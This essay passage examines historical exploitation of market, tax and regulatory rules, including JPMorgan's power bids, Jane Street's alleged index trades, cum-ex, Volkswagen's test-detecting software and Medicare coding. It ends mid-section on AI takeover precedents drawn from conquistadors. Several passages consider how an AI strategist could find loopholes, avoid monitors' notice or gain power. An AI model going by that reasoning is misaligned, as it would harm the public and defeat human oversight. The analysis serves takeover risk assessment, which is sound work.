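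Settlements over the western energy crisis eventually reached a nominal value of more than $6 billion, compared with the about $9 billion in refunds that California had claimed. Such totals can overstate the money recovered. Enron agreed to pay $1.52 billion of the total in 2005, but less than $50 million of this was cash. The rest consisted of claims against Enron itself, which was bankrupt and had many other creditors.

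### JPMorgan's power plants, 2010–2012

In 2009, California introduced a new market design that replaced the zones with separate prices at thousands of points on the grid. This removed the weakness behind Enron's congestion schemes. Congress had also given FERC the power to fine manipulators up to $1 million a day for each violation. The new design was much better, but it had its own flaw.

A power plant takes time to start, may burn a lot of fuel doing so, and may then have to run for many hours at a minimum output. If the grid operator orders a plant to run and the market price doesn't cover these costs, the owner loses money. The new rules therefore included make-up payments to cover the difference. To simplify the accounting, the rules let owners register start-up and minimum-running costs of up to twice the estimated amount.

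JPMorgan gained control of the output of several old gas plants in southern California when it bought the investment bank Bear Stearns. The plants were too inefficient to make money at ordinary prices, but JPMorgan's traders found that they could earn more from the make-up payments than from selling electricity.

The auction chose the cheapest offers, so JPMorgan offered power at minus $30 per megawatt-hour, as if it would pay people to take the power. This practically guaranteed that the operator would select its plants. JPMorgan then received the ordinary market price, plus a payment to bring its income up to its registered costs.

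Suppose a plant has to run at 100 megawatts for 24 hours, its true cost is $50 per megawatt-hour, and the market price is $35.

| | Without make-up payment | With make-up payment |
|---|---|---|
| Market income | $84,000 | $84,000 |
| Make-up payment | $0 | $156,000 |
| True cost | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Profit or loss | −$36,000 | +$120,000 |

The registered cost in this example is $240,000, twice the true cost. The rule was meant to save the owner from a loss of $36,000, but it gives the owner a profit of $120,000 for running a plant that nobody needed.

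When California's grid operator changed the rules in 2011 to stop the first version, the traders moved on to others. One worked because the auction planned each day separately. JPMorgan offered very cheap power for the last hour of the day, so the operator scheduled the plant to run at a high level. JPMorgan then asked for $999 per megawatt-hour, just under the maximum, for the first hours of the next day. A large plant can't shut down immediately, so the operator had to take some of that power while the plant slowed down. FERC counted 12 strategies in all, some in the Midwestern market.

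JPMorgan may have learned of the flaw from a job application. A trader who applied to the bank in 2010 had mentioned on a CV a flaw in the make-up payments, according to a 2014 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The bank hired the trader, and within months its team estimated that the strategies could earn between $1.5 billion and $2 billion by 2018.

JPMorgan used the strategies from September 2010 to November 2012. The markets' own monitors noticed the unusual payments within months and reported them to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). In July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million without admitting or denying that it had broken the rules. This included a $285 million fine and $125 million in returned profits, nearly all of it for Californian customers.

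The $410 million total was about 3.3 times the profits, a high rate of recovery. Even so, if a trader expected to keep $125 million when undetected and pay $410 million when caught, the scheme would be worth trying if the chance of being caught was below about 30%. JPMorgan's chance of being caught was probably much higher, because each make-up payment appeared in the records of an operator whose staff looked for unusual ones.

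### Jane Street in India, 2023–2025

In India, the alleged flaw was a difference in size between two connected markets. Bank Nifty is an index based on the prices of 12 bank shares on the National Stock Exchange. Traders could buy options on the index that expired every week, and the value of an expiring option depended on the level of the index at the end of that day.

Far more money was at stake in the options than in the shares. *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), a National Stock Exchange of India circular that reproduces the regulator's full order, reports that options trading on 17 January 2024 was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the shares themselves. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options that day, while only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares. Anyone able to move share prices could change the value of positions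 in the much larger options market.

SEBI alleges that Jane Street did this on 21 days and used a two-part strategy on 15 of them. The most profitable day was 17 January. The index opened that day at 46,574, about 3% below the previous day's close of 48,125, after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Jane Street then traded as follows, with amounts in crore rupees. One crore is ten million, and 100 crore rupees were worth about $12 million at the time.

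| Period | Bank shares and futures | Options on the index |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 9:22 | Bought 572 (six largest banks) | Added bets on a fall equivalent to 8,751 |
| 9:15 to 11:47, including the above | Bought 4,370 | Added bets on a fall equivalent to 32,115 |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold 5,372 | Closed the bets or let them expire |
| Result for the day | Lost 61.6 | Gained 734.9 |

A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The figures for options are "cash equivalents", which measure how much a position's value changes when the index moves. If the index fell by 1%, a bet equivalent to 32,115 crore would gain about 321 crore, while the shares and futures bought in the morning would lose only about 44 crore.

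In SEBI's account, the morning purchases held up the index. As a result, options that pay out when the index rises were overpriced, and options that pay out when it falls were underpriced. Jane Street sold the overpriced options and bought the underpriced ones. In the afternoon it sold the shares and futures aggressively, and the index fell, closing at 46,064.

Buying a large amount of shares and selling them a few hours later normally loses money, because the trades themselves move the price against the trader. But this loss was small compared with the options position. The day's loss was 61.6 crore and the added bets came to 32,115 crore, so a fall of less than 0.2% in the index would have covered the loss. Over the 15 days, Jane Street lost 199.7 crore on the shares and futures and gained 3,914 crore on the options.

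#### How strong SEBI's evidence is

Jane Street denies manipulation and says the trades were conventional index arbitrage, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). Index arbitrage exploits gaps between the price of the shares and the price that the options imply. The two sides of such a trade should be about the same size, so that the trader profits from the gap whichever way the market moves. Jane Street's added options position was 7.3 times as large as its position in shares and futures, so arbitrage could explain only about a seventh of it, and the rest was a bet that the market would fall. Such a bet is legal, and a trader who expects a fall may reasonably hold some shares as protection. The dispute is about whether Jane Street bought the shares to mislead the people on the other side of its options trades.

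One of SEBI's measures exaggerates Jane Street's influence on prices. For every trade, SEBI calculated the change in price from the previous trade, then added up the changes. By this measure, Jane Street's purchases that morning pushed ICICI Bank's shares up by 1,653 rupees and everyone else's trades pushed them down by 1,659, though the shares cost only about 994 rupees. The totals are so large because prices constantly bounce by a fraction of a rupee between what buyers offer and what sellers ask, and the method attributes each upward bounce to whoever was buying. The measure shows that Jane Street bought persistently and was willing to pay the asking price, but not how much its buying raised the share price.

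The index rose by 603 points, or 1.3%, in the first eight minutes, while Jane Street was buying. That looks more damaging, but 240 of those points came in the first minute, when, by SEBI's own measure, other traders caused most of the rise in HDFC Bank and ICICI Bank, the two heaviest shares in the index. Shares that have just dropped 3% also often recover a little on their own.

The order probably overstates the gains as well. SEBI counted all of Jane Street's profit from the relevant index options on the 21 days, without subtracting the firm's losses on the shares or what it would have earned without trading them. Indian case law allows a regulator to ignore a manipulator's expenses, but the resulting total is a poor estimate of how much manipulation added to the profit. SEBI also chose most of the days from a list of Jane Street's 30 most profitable days in these options. If the firm traded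 in the same way on days when it lost money, those days wouldn't be on the list.

The repetition is harder to explain innocently. On 15 days the firm reversed large trades within hours, and it lost money on them overall. On the other six days, SEBI alleges, it traded heavily near the close to move the index in a direction that benefited its expiring options. Three of those six days were in May 2025, after the exchange had warned the firm in February to avoid such patterns.

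Jane Street's lawyers replied that bank shares sometimes rose while the firm was selling, as Deccan Chronicle reported. That shows that other traders were sometimes stronger, but a failed attempt to move a price is still an attempt. The lawyers' better argument, reported in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026), is that the exchange and SEBI's surveillance department had each examined trading from January 2023 to April 2024 and found no evidence of manipulation. That period includes 12 of the 21 days, among them 17 January. If their description is accurate, trained investigators looked at the same trades and disagreed about them.

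#### Discovery and repayment

Jane Street's own lawsuit drew attention to its trades. In 2024 it sued a rival, Millennium Management, and two former employees over a secret trading strategy. A hearing revealed that the strategy involved Indian options, and SEBI began to look at the trades after newspapers reported this in April. The first of the 21 days was 31 August 2023, so SEBI started looking almost eight months later and took another 14 months to act.

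SEBI's order of July 2025 barred Jane Street from trading in India and impounded 4,843.57 crore rupees. The money is a deposit that the firm would get back if it won its case, although The Tribune's *SEBI imposes highest-ever penalty of Rs 4,843.57 crore on Jane Street Group* called it a penalty. Jane Street paid the full amount into escrow on 14 July 2025, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) reported. SEBI lifted the trading ban later that month, but by October 2026 the firm still hadn't resumed trading in India.

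In 2025 the appeals tribunal told SEBI to pause its hearings with Jane Street, which delayed any final order, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jane Street vs SEBI*. In October 2026 the two sides were still arguing about documents. SEBI's lawyer said that the order would probably be withdrawn if Jane Street could show that it hadn't manipulated the market. Business Standard reported that SEBI was still calling the matter an investigation when the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents on 21 October. No court has yet decided whether the trades were manipulation.

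In September 2026 SEBI acted against two related local firms, Prrsaar Sampada and Chaubara Eats, over similar trading in the options and futures of 23 individual companies. It alleges that they placed large options orders above and below the market price, then bought and sold futures to move the price until other traders accepted those orders. According to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026), SEBI froze 28.12 crore rupees, less than 1% of the sum in the Jane Street case.

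The trading supposedly began in December 2025, and the exchange was questioning Prrsaar by February. Surveillance systems had flagged large profits on options alongside losses on futures in the same shares, the pattern SEBI had described in the Jane Street order. Prrsaar stopped, but investigators later found similar trades at Chaubara that continued until June. Indian regulators seem to have become much faster at spotting the pattern, though smaller firms trading in less active shares may also have been easier to notice.

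### The size of the gains and where they came from

No single measure of market size fits all four cases, so the percentages below are only a rough guide.

| Case | Gain | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling, 1992 | About $1 billion (Soros's fund) | One day's currency trading in London, about $290 billion | 0.3% |
| California, summer 2000 | About $4.1 billion (all suppliers) | Spending on wholesale power that summer, $8.98 billion | 46% |
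| JPMorgan, 2010–2012 | $125 million | Spending on wholesale power in California, about $8 billion a year | 0.7% |
| Jane Street, 17 January 2024 (alleged) | 735 crore rupees | Options trading that day, in cash equivalents | 0.007% |
| | | Trading in the 12 bank shares that day | 2.5% |

Spending is a more meaningful comparison than trading volume, which counts the same money each time it changes hands. Relative to spending, the withholding in California stands out. It needed the least ingenuity of any of the schemes, yet it cost far more than Enron's elaborate ones.

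Capital or access was essential in every case. Many people in 1992 thought that the pound would fall, but few could borrow billions of pounds to bet on it. California's suppliers had to own power plants, and JPMorgan had to control them. Somebody without a plant would have earned nothing from understanding the make-up payments. Jane Street had the money to buy 4,370 crore rupees' worth of shares and futures in one morning, and it had an Indian subsidiary. Foreign investors may not buy and sell the same shares within a day in India, but a local company can, even if foreigners own it. SEBI accepts that this arrangement didn't specifically break the rules for foreign investors.

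SEBI attributes Jane Street's profits to its "immense trading, financial and technological prowess", as quoted in Global Trading's *SEBI draws the line between trading prowess and market manipulation*, but SEBI's order doesn't separate the three. Jane Street made 36,502 crore rupees in India between January 2023 and March 2025, and only about 12% of that came on days SEBI has challenged. Some of the rest may reflect skill at pricing options, which would make the firm a strong strategist even without manipulation. SEBI hasn't finished investigating those other days.

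Skill mattered most in the JPMorgan case. The power plants were losing money until someone read the payment rules closely, and the traders kept finding new variants of their strategy as the operator blocked old ones. An AI could plausibly do this kind of work now, because the rules were public, detailed and partly mathematical, and each day's payment showed whether a strategy had worked. An AI working for a company that already owned power plants could have tested every combination of bids against a copy of the rules before submitting any.

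The same features helped the market's monitors, who could see the rules, the bids and the payments. JPMorgan's traders expected up to $2 billion and kept none of the $125 million they made. A better strategist might have found more variants of the scheme, or taken less from each to avoid attention, but the most profitable variants would still have produced the largest unexplained payments.

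## How companies and individuals exploited taxes, tests and public programmes

A flaw in a tax rule or a public programme usually stays just as profitable when more people exploit it, whereas competition soon shrinks a trader's profit from a mispriced share. Only officials can fix the flaw, so it lasts until they notice it and have a reason to act.

### Cash WinFall, 2004–2012

In 2004 the Massachusetts state lottery introduced Cash WinFall, a game in which players paid $2 and picked six numbers from 1 to 46. Anyone who matched all six won a jackpot that grew from one draw to the next. Once the jackpot reached about $2 million and nobody won it, the money "rolled down" into the prizes for matching three, four or five numbers.

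In *How to Win the Lottery*, Roe (2024) calculated a ticket's expected value, the average amount it would return over many draws.

| Numbers matched | Chance | Normal prize | Roll-down prize | Normal value per ticket | Roll-down value per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 7 | Free ticket | Free ticket | $0.29 | $0.29 |
| Three | 1 in 47 | $5 | $26.85 | $0.11 | $0.57 |
| Four | 1 in 800 | $150 | $807.52 | $0.19 | $1.01 |
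| Five | 1 in 39,000 | $4,000 | $22,096 | $0.10 | $0.57 |
| Total (before rounding) | | | | $0.69 | $2.43 |

On an ordinary day, a $2 ticket returned 69 cents on average, excluding the jackpot. On a roll-down day it returned $2.43, unless somebody won the jackpot and left nothing to roll down. Roe estimates the chance of this at about 1 in 7.5 when players buy 1.25 million tickets. That risk lowers the average return to about $2.20. Including the buyer's own small chance of winning the jackpot raises it to about $2.46.

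Someone who bought a few tickets would still probably lose, because much of the value came from rare prizes. A Boston University mathematician estimated that $100,000 worth of tickets had a 72% chance of making a profit, and that $500,000 worth had almost no risk of a loss, according to *Massachusetts lottery woes* (2011), a Boston Globe article that MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reprinted.

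Gerald Selbee, a retired shopkeeper in Michigan, noticed the flaw in that state's version of the game in 2003, within minutes of reading a brochure. When Michigan closed its game two years later, he and his wife Marjorie started driving 700 miles to Massachusetts for each roll-down. They printed tickets in two small shops from 5.30am to 6pm, then spent up to ten days in a motel sorting them. Over 43 draws in Massachusetts their company bet $17.3 million and won $24.2 million, according to HuffPost Highline.

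James Harvey, an MIT student, found the same flaw in a few days while comparing lotteries for a study project in 2005. His group bet between $17 million and $18 million over seven years and made at least $3.5 million, the state inspector general estimated (The Tech, *Inspector General's Report on 'MIT Group'*, 2012). The lottery didn't accept computer-printed betting slips, so the students filled in hundreds of thousands of ovals by hand.

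Competition reduced these profits because the syndicates shared the same prizes. In August 2010 the MIT group found a way to keep the other syndicates out. The jackpot was $1.6 million, so the lottery had not announced a roll-down and the Selbees stayed at home. The students pushed the jackpot past $2 million by buying 700,000 tickets in a few days, and made a profit of about $700,000.

The lottery had known about the syndicates since 2005. Shops needed its approval to sell more than $5,000 worth of tickets a day, and it kept approving the shops the syndicates used. A compliance officer who watched the Selbees' operation in 2010 reported that it ran smoothly, and a colleague joked about joining them after retirement.

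Officials had little reason to object. The state kept 40% of ticket sales, whoever won, so it received about $16 million of the $40 million the syndicates spent. The shops earned a 5% commission. The syndicates' profits came from other players, whose losing bets in ordinary weeks had built up the jackpot.

The Globe published its story on 31 July 2011 after a tip from a state employee. The lottery ended the syndicates' dominance by suspending seven shops and limiting sales, and it closed the game early in 2012. The Massachusetts state treasurer admitted in the office's *Comment on Report by Office of the Inspector General* that the lottery should have acted without a newspaper having to expose it.

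The inspector general, Gregory Sullivan, concluded in 2012 that the game had been a financial success for the lottery. It had earned the state nearly $120 million, and heavy betting did not change anybody's odds as long as the lottery announced the roll-down in advance. A lottery exists to raise money, so most of the syndicates' betting hardly counts as exploitation, but the forced roll-down does because it worked by keeping other players uninformed.

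Sullivan estimated that the syndicates spent $40 million and won $48 million, according to The Tech's *Lottery officials knew about Cash WinFall's flaws* (2012). The implied profit of $8 million is probably too low, because the Selbees' $6.9 million and the MIT group's $3.5 million already add up to $10.4 million, and there were other syndicates.

Several people independently found the flaw with fairly simple mathematics, but few were willing to do the tedious work of exploiting it. Mohan Srivastava, a statistician, learned to predict the winning tickets in a Canadian scratch-card game, but he worked out that using the method wasn't worth his time and reported that game's flaw instead. An AI could check the rules of every lottery in the world in an afternoon, but people would still have to buy the tickets.

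### The cum-ex trades

Cum-ex cost taxpayers far more and required banks rather than corner shops. The name, Latin for "with-without", refers to selling shares with a dividend and delivering them without it.

Until 2012, a German company that paid a dividend sent part of it to the tax office. Some shareholders, including banks, could claim this tax back with a certificate from the bank that held their shares. Suppose a block of shares is worth €2,000 just before a dividend of €100, and the tax is 25%.

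1. Investor A owns the shares. Just before the dividend date, B sells the same number of shares to C for €2,000, with the dividend, although B doesn't have any yet. Delivery takes a few days.
2. The company pays the dividend. A receives €75, the tax office receives €25, and A's bank issues a certificate for €25.
3. The shares are now worth €1,900. B buys them from A at that price and delivers them to C, together with €75 to replace the dividend that C missed.
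4. To C's bank, the €75 looks like a dividend after tax, so it issues a second certificate for €25.

A and C now each claim €25, although the tax office received only €25 in total. C paid €2,000 and has shares worth €1,900, €75 in cash and a €25 refund, so C breaks even. B received €2,000 and spent €1,975, so the second refund ends up as B's €25 profit. The participants shared this profit by adjusting the prices of their trades. Since the outcome hardly depended on the share price, they could trade billions of euros' worth of shares this way.

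Germany's banking association warned the finance ministry about double certificates in 2002. From 2007, a new law required the seller's bank to withhold tax on the replacement payment in step 3, but it applied only to banks in Germany, so sellers used foreign banks and the trades continued. In 2012 the government moved the duty to withhold tax from the company to the bank that holds the investor's shares. The same bank now withholds the tax and certifies it, so it knows whether the tax was paid.

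#### Losses, recoveries and convictions

Estimates of Germany's losses from cum-ex claims range from about €7 billion to more than €10 billion. Other European governments also paid out on these claims, and Mondaq puts the total cost in the tens of billions of euros.

It is unclear how much Germany has recovered. By the end of 2023, its tax authorities had dealt with 380 suspected cases worth about €3.8 billion, closed 174 of them and recovered about €3.1 billion, according to government figures that the accounting firm PwC reported. That would be between 30% and 45% of the estimated losses. But a lawyer who represents defendants told the pensions magazine IPE that the authorities had recovered only a few hundred million euros. The government's figure may include refunds that tax offices refused to pay, which would explain part of the difference.

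The participants had legal opinions saying the trades were lawful, and Germany's highest criminal court ruled only in 2021 that the trades were tax evasion. The lawyer who spoke to IPE counted more than 1,700 people under investigation and between 30 and 40 convicted. Hanno Berger, a former tax inspector who became the best-known adviser on cum-ex, received an eight-year prison sentence and lost an appeal against it, as International Tax Review's *This week in tax* reported.

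Trials continued long after the trades stopped. In December 2025 a Frankfurt court sentenced two former bankers to about two and a half years each for deals that cost taxpayers €45 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Bankers Convicted Over €45 Million in Fortis Cum-Ex Deals* (2025). The following month a former bank board member who had become one of the prosecutors' main informants received a suspended sentence and lost €1.6 million in assets, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Varengold Board Member Convicted in German Cum-Ex Probe* (2026).

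A related trade, cum-cum, has cost Germany more. Foreign investors who couldn't reclaim the dividend tax transferred their shares to a German bank shortly before the dividend date. The bank claimed the tax back, returned the shares and split the refund with the investors. The tax office refunded the tax only once, but to a bank that held the shares just long enough to claim it. Banks treated this as ordinary tax planning, and the authorities rarely challenged it before parliament restricted it in 2016. Researchers at the University of Mannheim put the loss between 2000 and 2020 at nearly €29 billion, according to *Cum-Ex* (Wrede, 2025). Banks, insurers and other firms surveyed by Germany's financial regulator reported actual or potential costs from cum-cum of €4.82 billion, according to Euronext, which is about a sixth of that loss.

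### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

American regulators measured a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver followed a published schedule of speeds. The schedule made results comparable between cars, but it also meant that carmakers knew exactly what the test would look like.

Volkswagen's engineers could not design a diesel engine that met both the American limit on nitrogen oxides and the company's other goals. So they wrote software that recognised the emissions test, according to *Information*, the criminal charge against the engineer James Liang. The software checked signs such as the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers. When the readings matched a test, the software turned the emission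 controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars at times emitted more than 40 times the permitted amount, Automotive Fleet reported.

Volkswagen sold nearly 600,000 of these cars in the United States from 2009 to 2015 and about 11 million worldwide. They passed every official laboratory test. The fraud came to light because researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on ordinary roads. A non-profit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, hired them in 2013 to test three diesel cars, expecting to find that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in the back of each car, drove around California, and took one car to Seattle and back.

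A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The researchers published their results in 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating, because a fault could also have explained the high emissions.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. Regulators tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators threatened not to approve its next year's models. It later pleaded guilty to three crimes, including obstructing justice by destroying documents, according to the Justice Department.

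Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American penalties, and the total cost, including buying back and repairing cars, had reached about $21 billion by March 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). By 2020 the company put the worldwide total at €31.3 billion.

Nobody knows how much Volkswagen gained. If honest emission controls would have cost an extra €300 per car, the company saved €3.3 billion on 11 million cars, about a tenth of what the scandal cost it. The fraud would then have been worth attempting only if the chance of discovery was below about 10%. The engineers had planned well for the official test, but the cars were on public roads for years, where any outsider with suitable equipment could expose the fraud.

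Other carmakers sold diesels that were much dirtier on the road than in the laboratory. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation found that modern European diesels emitted on average about seven times the European limit in normal driving. European law allowed manufacturers to reduce emission controls when necessary to protect the engine. Many relied on this exception in ordinary weather, and national authorities mostly accepted it. The EU's highest court interpreted the exception much more narrowly in 2020. Some of these companies paid fines and recalled cars, but none faced costs close to Volkswagen's.

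### Diagnosis coding in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member to provide these benefits. Insurers would try to avoid sick people if the amount were the same for everyone, so the government pays more for members with more recorded illnesses.

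In 2022, an insurer received $8,010 a year for an 80-year-old man with diabetes, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. If the insurer also recorded vascular disease, it received $11,630, whether or not the man needed any more treatment that year.

Medicare pays private insurers for each diagnosis based on what patients with that diagnosis cost in traditional Medicare. Doctors in traditional Medicare earn most of their money from the procedures they perform, so they often leave minor or old conditions out of their records. Private insurers get more money when these conditions are recorded, so they review patients' old records and arrange home visits to find them. A newly recorded illness can be real and still lead to an overpayment, because the patient costs no more than a similar patient in traditional Medicare whose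 doctor didn't record it. Some insurers also submit false diagnoses, which is fraud.

MedPAC compares what the government pays private insurers with what it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare.

| | 2023 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Excess from diagnosis coding | $38 billion | $22 billion |
| Excess from favourable selection | $40 billion | $57 billion |
| Total excess, including smaller differences | $80 billion | $76 billion |
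| Total excess relative to traditional Medicare | 21% | 14% |

Favourable selection means that people are more likely to join private plans if their care costs less than their recorded illnesses would predict. This can happen without the insurer doing anything, so the coding figure is a better measure of exploitation. MedPAC estimates that coding will have added $233 billion to payments from 2007 to 2026.

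All of this has happened in public. Since 2010 the law has required Medicare's administrators to reduce private insurers' risk scores, the numbers that summarise each member's recorded illnesses, to allow for the insurers' heavier recording of diagnoses. The administrators may reduce the scores by more than the legal minimum, now 5.9%, but never have. In 2026 the scores will be about 10% too high before the reduction and about 4% too high after it.

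Medicare made a better repair between 2024 and 2026, when it phased in a new formula that ignored or limited diagnoses private insurers recorded unusually often. The formula is the main reason the excess from coding fell by $16 billion. But the programme was growing, and the excess from selection rose by $17 billion over the same period.

Insurers dispute these estimates. In an industry group's memo titled *MedPAC*, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by Medicare's leaders that puts the coding difference at 1.5–2%, compared with MedPAC's 4%. If the two figures are comparable, the excess would be about $8–11 billion a year instead of $22 billion. However, several recent studies of earlier years found slightly more coding than MedPAC did. The USC Schaeffer Center points out that MedPAC's total includes some payments that Congress intended, such as bonuses for highly rated plans.

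The insurers spend much of the excess on extra benefits such as dental care and glasses, which attract members. MedPAC describes two otherwise identical plans, one with an average risk score of 0.97 and the other with 1.03 because it records more diagnoses. The first can offer each member extra benefits worth $15 a month, and the second can offer $52. An insurer that codes modestly will lose customers to one that codes aggressively, so competition spreads the practice, whereas in a share market it removes opportunities for excess profit.

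The work also suits AI better than most kinds of exploitation do, because searching millions of medical records for illnesses that nobody has billed for takes patience and some medical knowledge, but not brilliant strategy.

### Profit shifting by multinationals

A multinational company can reduce its taxes by moving profits to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Suppose its German business makes €100 million a year and is taxed at 30%. If a subsidiary in a country without corporate tax owns the company's trademark and charges the German business €80 million a year to use it, the company saves €24 million in tax. The subsidiary is supposed to charge what an unrelated company would. But nobody else rents that trademark, so a tax inspector has little to compare the price with.

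In *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), the economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated how much profit companies move in this way. They compared how much profit foreign-owned and local firms in each country made per dollar of wages. The figures were similar in most countries. In tax havens, foreign-owned firms reported far more, as much as $8 in Ireland, while local firms typically made 30 to 40 cents.

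The economists compared foreign-owned firms' profits with what local firms would have made on the same wages, and treated the excess as profit shifted from other countries. If a foreign-owned firm in Ireland paid $100 million in wages and reported profits of $800 million, and local firms would have made $40 million on the same wages, they would count $760 million as shifted. By this method, multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries in 2015. Wier and Zucman later put the share for 2019 at 37%, or nearly $1 trillion. It had been below 2% in 1975. They estimated that the shifting in 2019 cost governments about a tenth of their corporate tax revenue.

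The method assumes that, without profit shifting, foreign-owned firms in havens would be no more profitable than local ones. But a drug company's Irish factory may really be more profitable than an Irish bakery, so profit shifting could account for only part of the gap. Other economists, including Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson, have shown that some common estimates of profit shifting count the same profits twice, once in the subsidiary that earns them and again in the company that owns it. Even if the true figure were only half as large, governments would be losing more than $100 billion a year.

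#### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax wherever they report profits. If a subsidiary pays less, another country where the group operates can collect the difference. Many countries, including EU members, began applying the rules in 2024.

A 15% minimum tax reduces the gain from profit shifting but doesn't remove it. Moving €100 of profit from a country with a 30% tax to one with no tax used to save €30 and now saves €15. Moving it to Ireland, where the usual rate was already 12.5%, used to save €17.50 and now saves €15. Companies can also exclude some profit from the minimum if they have staff and buildings in the low-tax country.

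The agreement has since weakened. The United States objected to other countries taxing its companies, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American groups from the main rules for collecting the difference abroad. A low-tax country can still raise its own tax on them to 15%, and many havens have done so because the money would otherwise have gone to other governments. Companies' first detailed returns were due only in the middle of 2026, so it is too early to know how much less profit they are shifting.

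### Hidden and open schemes compared

In these cases, the schemes that were lawful or that officials tolerated seem to have been larger and lasted longer than the hidden, illegal ones, which came to an end.

| Scheme | How open it was | Estimated gain or public loss | Period | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash WinFall syndicates | Officials knew | More than $10 million gained | 2005–2012 | Yes |
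| Cum-ex, Germany | Hidden from most tax offices | €7 billion to over €10 billion lost | About 2001–2011 | Yes |
| Cum-cum, Germany | Tolerated for years | Nearly €29 billion lost | 2000–2020 | Restricted since 2016 |
| Volkswagen's software | Hidden | Gain unknown | 2009–2015 in the US | Yes |
| Medicare Advantage coding | Open | $233 billion lost | 2007–2026 | No |
| Profit shifting | Open and mostly lawful | Roughly $250 billion lost in 2019 | Since at least the 1970s | No |

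The two German trades are the fairest comparison because they involved the same tax and often the same banks. Cum-cum cost about three or four times as much as cum-ex, but the estimate for cum-cum covers 21 years and the one for cum-ex about 11. Per year, it cost only about one and a half to two times as much, so tolerance made the scheme larger mainly by letting it run longer.

Cash WinFall is an exception, because officials knew all about it and the syndicates still made only a few million dollars a year. The jackpot limited their winnings. A scheme can become very large only where the rule being exploited governs a lot of money, as in American healthcare and corporate taxation.

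Open schemes also have many more participants, so their totals are a poor guide to what one exploiter could gain. But the difference remains when the totals are divided among the participants. The suspected cum-ex cases in Germany averaged €10 million each. The ten largest Medicare Advantage insurers cover 81% of members, and if they received the same share of the $22 billion, they would average about $1.8 billion each in a single year. They could gain that much only because they already had millions of members.

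Selection bias also affects the comparison. The hidden schemes in the table are only those that investigators found, and nobody knows how large the undiscovered ones are, whereas open schemes are on record from the start. The evidence that hidden schemes end is therefore much weaker than the good evidence that open ones last.

A strategist can't always tell in advance whether a scheme is legal. The cum-ex traders believed they had found a loophole, or at least had lawyers who wrote that they had, but courts disagreed a decade later. Someone who wanted large gains with little risk would choose schemes that were more clearly legal, and would look for rules that pay out a lot and have beneficiaries who will defend them. Medicare Advantage has about 35 million members, many of whom would lose benefits if the overpayments stopped. Governments of low-tax countries have often defended the companies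 that report profits there. Drug makers that use patent rules to delay cheaper copies are in a similar position. AI systems that search tax law could find more loopholes of this kind, but keeping a loophole open after it becomes public takes political influence.

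## When strategic skill has led to political power

Anyone with enough political power can keep a profitable loophole open or create new ones. Money doesn't automatically bring that power. George Soros's fund made about $1 billion when the pound fell in 1992, but it gained no say over British policy. Still, a few people have used a modest advantage in strategy to gain control of a government or part of one.

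### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that an AI might not need to be stronger than everyone else combined to take over the world. He cites three conquerors from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro the Inca empire in Peru, both for Spain, while Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues that their technology and diplomacy were "better but not that much better" than those of their opponents, so an AI with a similar lead might also conquer a great deal.

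Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés gathered allies on the way there, entered the city as a guest and took the emperor hostage. His expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice the size of his own soon arrived to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan then drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them, but the rest recovered in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs. In May 1521 Cortés began the final siege with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors.

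In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process". A commander wins over one group, uses its soldiers to defeat the next, and grows stronger with each victory. If a force of 500 tripled every time it won, five victories would bring it to about 120,000.

The difficulty is winning five times in a row. Someone with an even chance each time would succeed 3% of the time. A moderately superhuman strategist who won each time with 64% probability, as in the chess example, would succeed 11% of the time. The advantage more than triples the chance of success, but failure remains much more likely. Real campaigns can continue after a loss, as when Cortés survived a disastrous defeat and tried again.

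Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca emperor in 1532. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him for months, then killed him and ruled through puppets. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes faced enemies with more cannon, but by 1513 he had taken Goa in India and Malacca in what is now Malaysia.

#### Skill, equipment and disease

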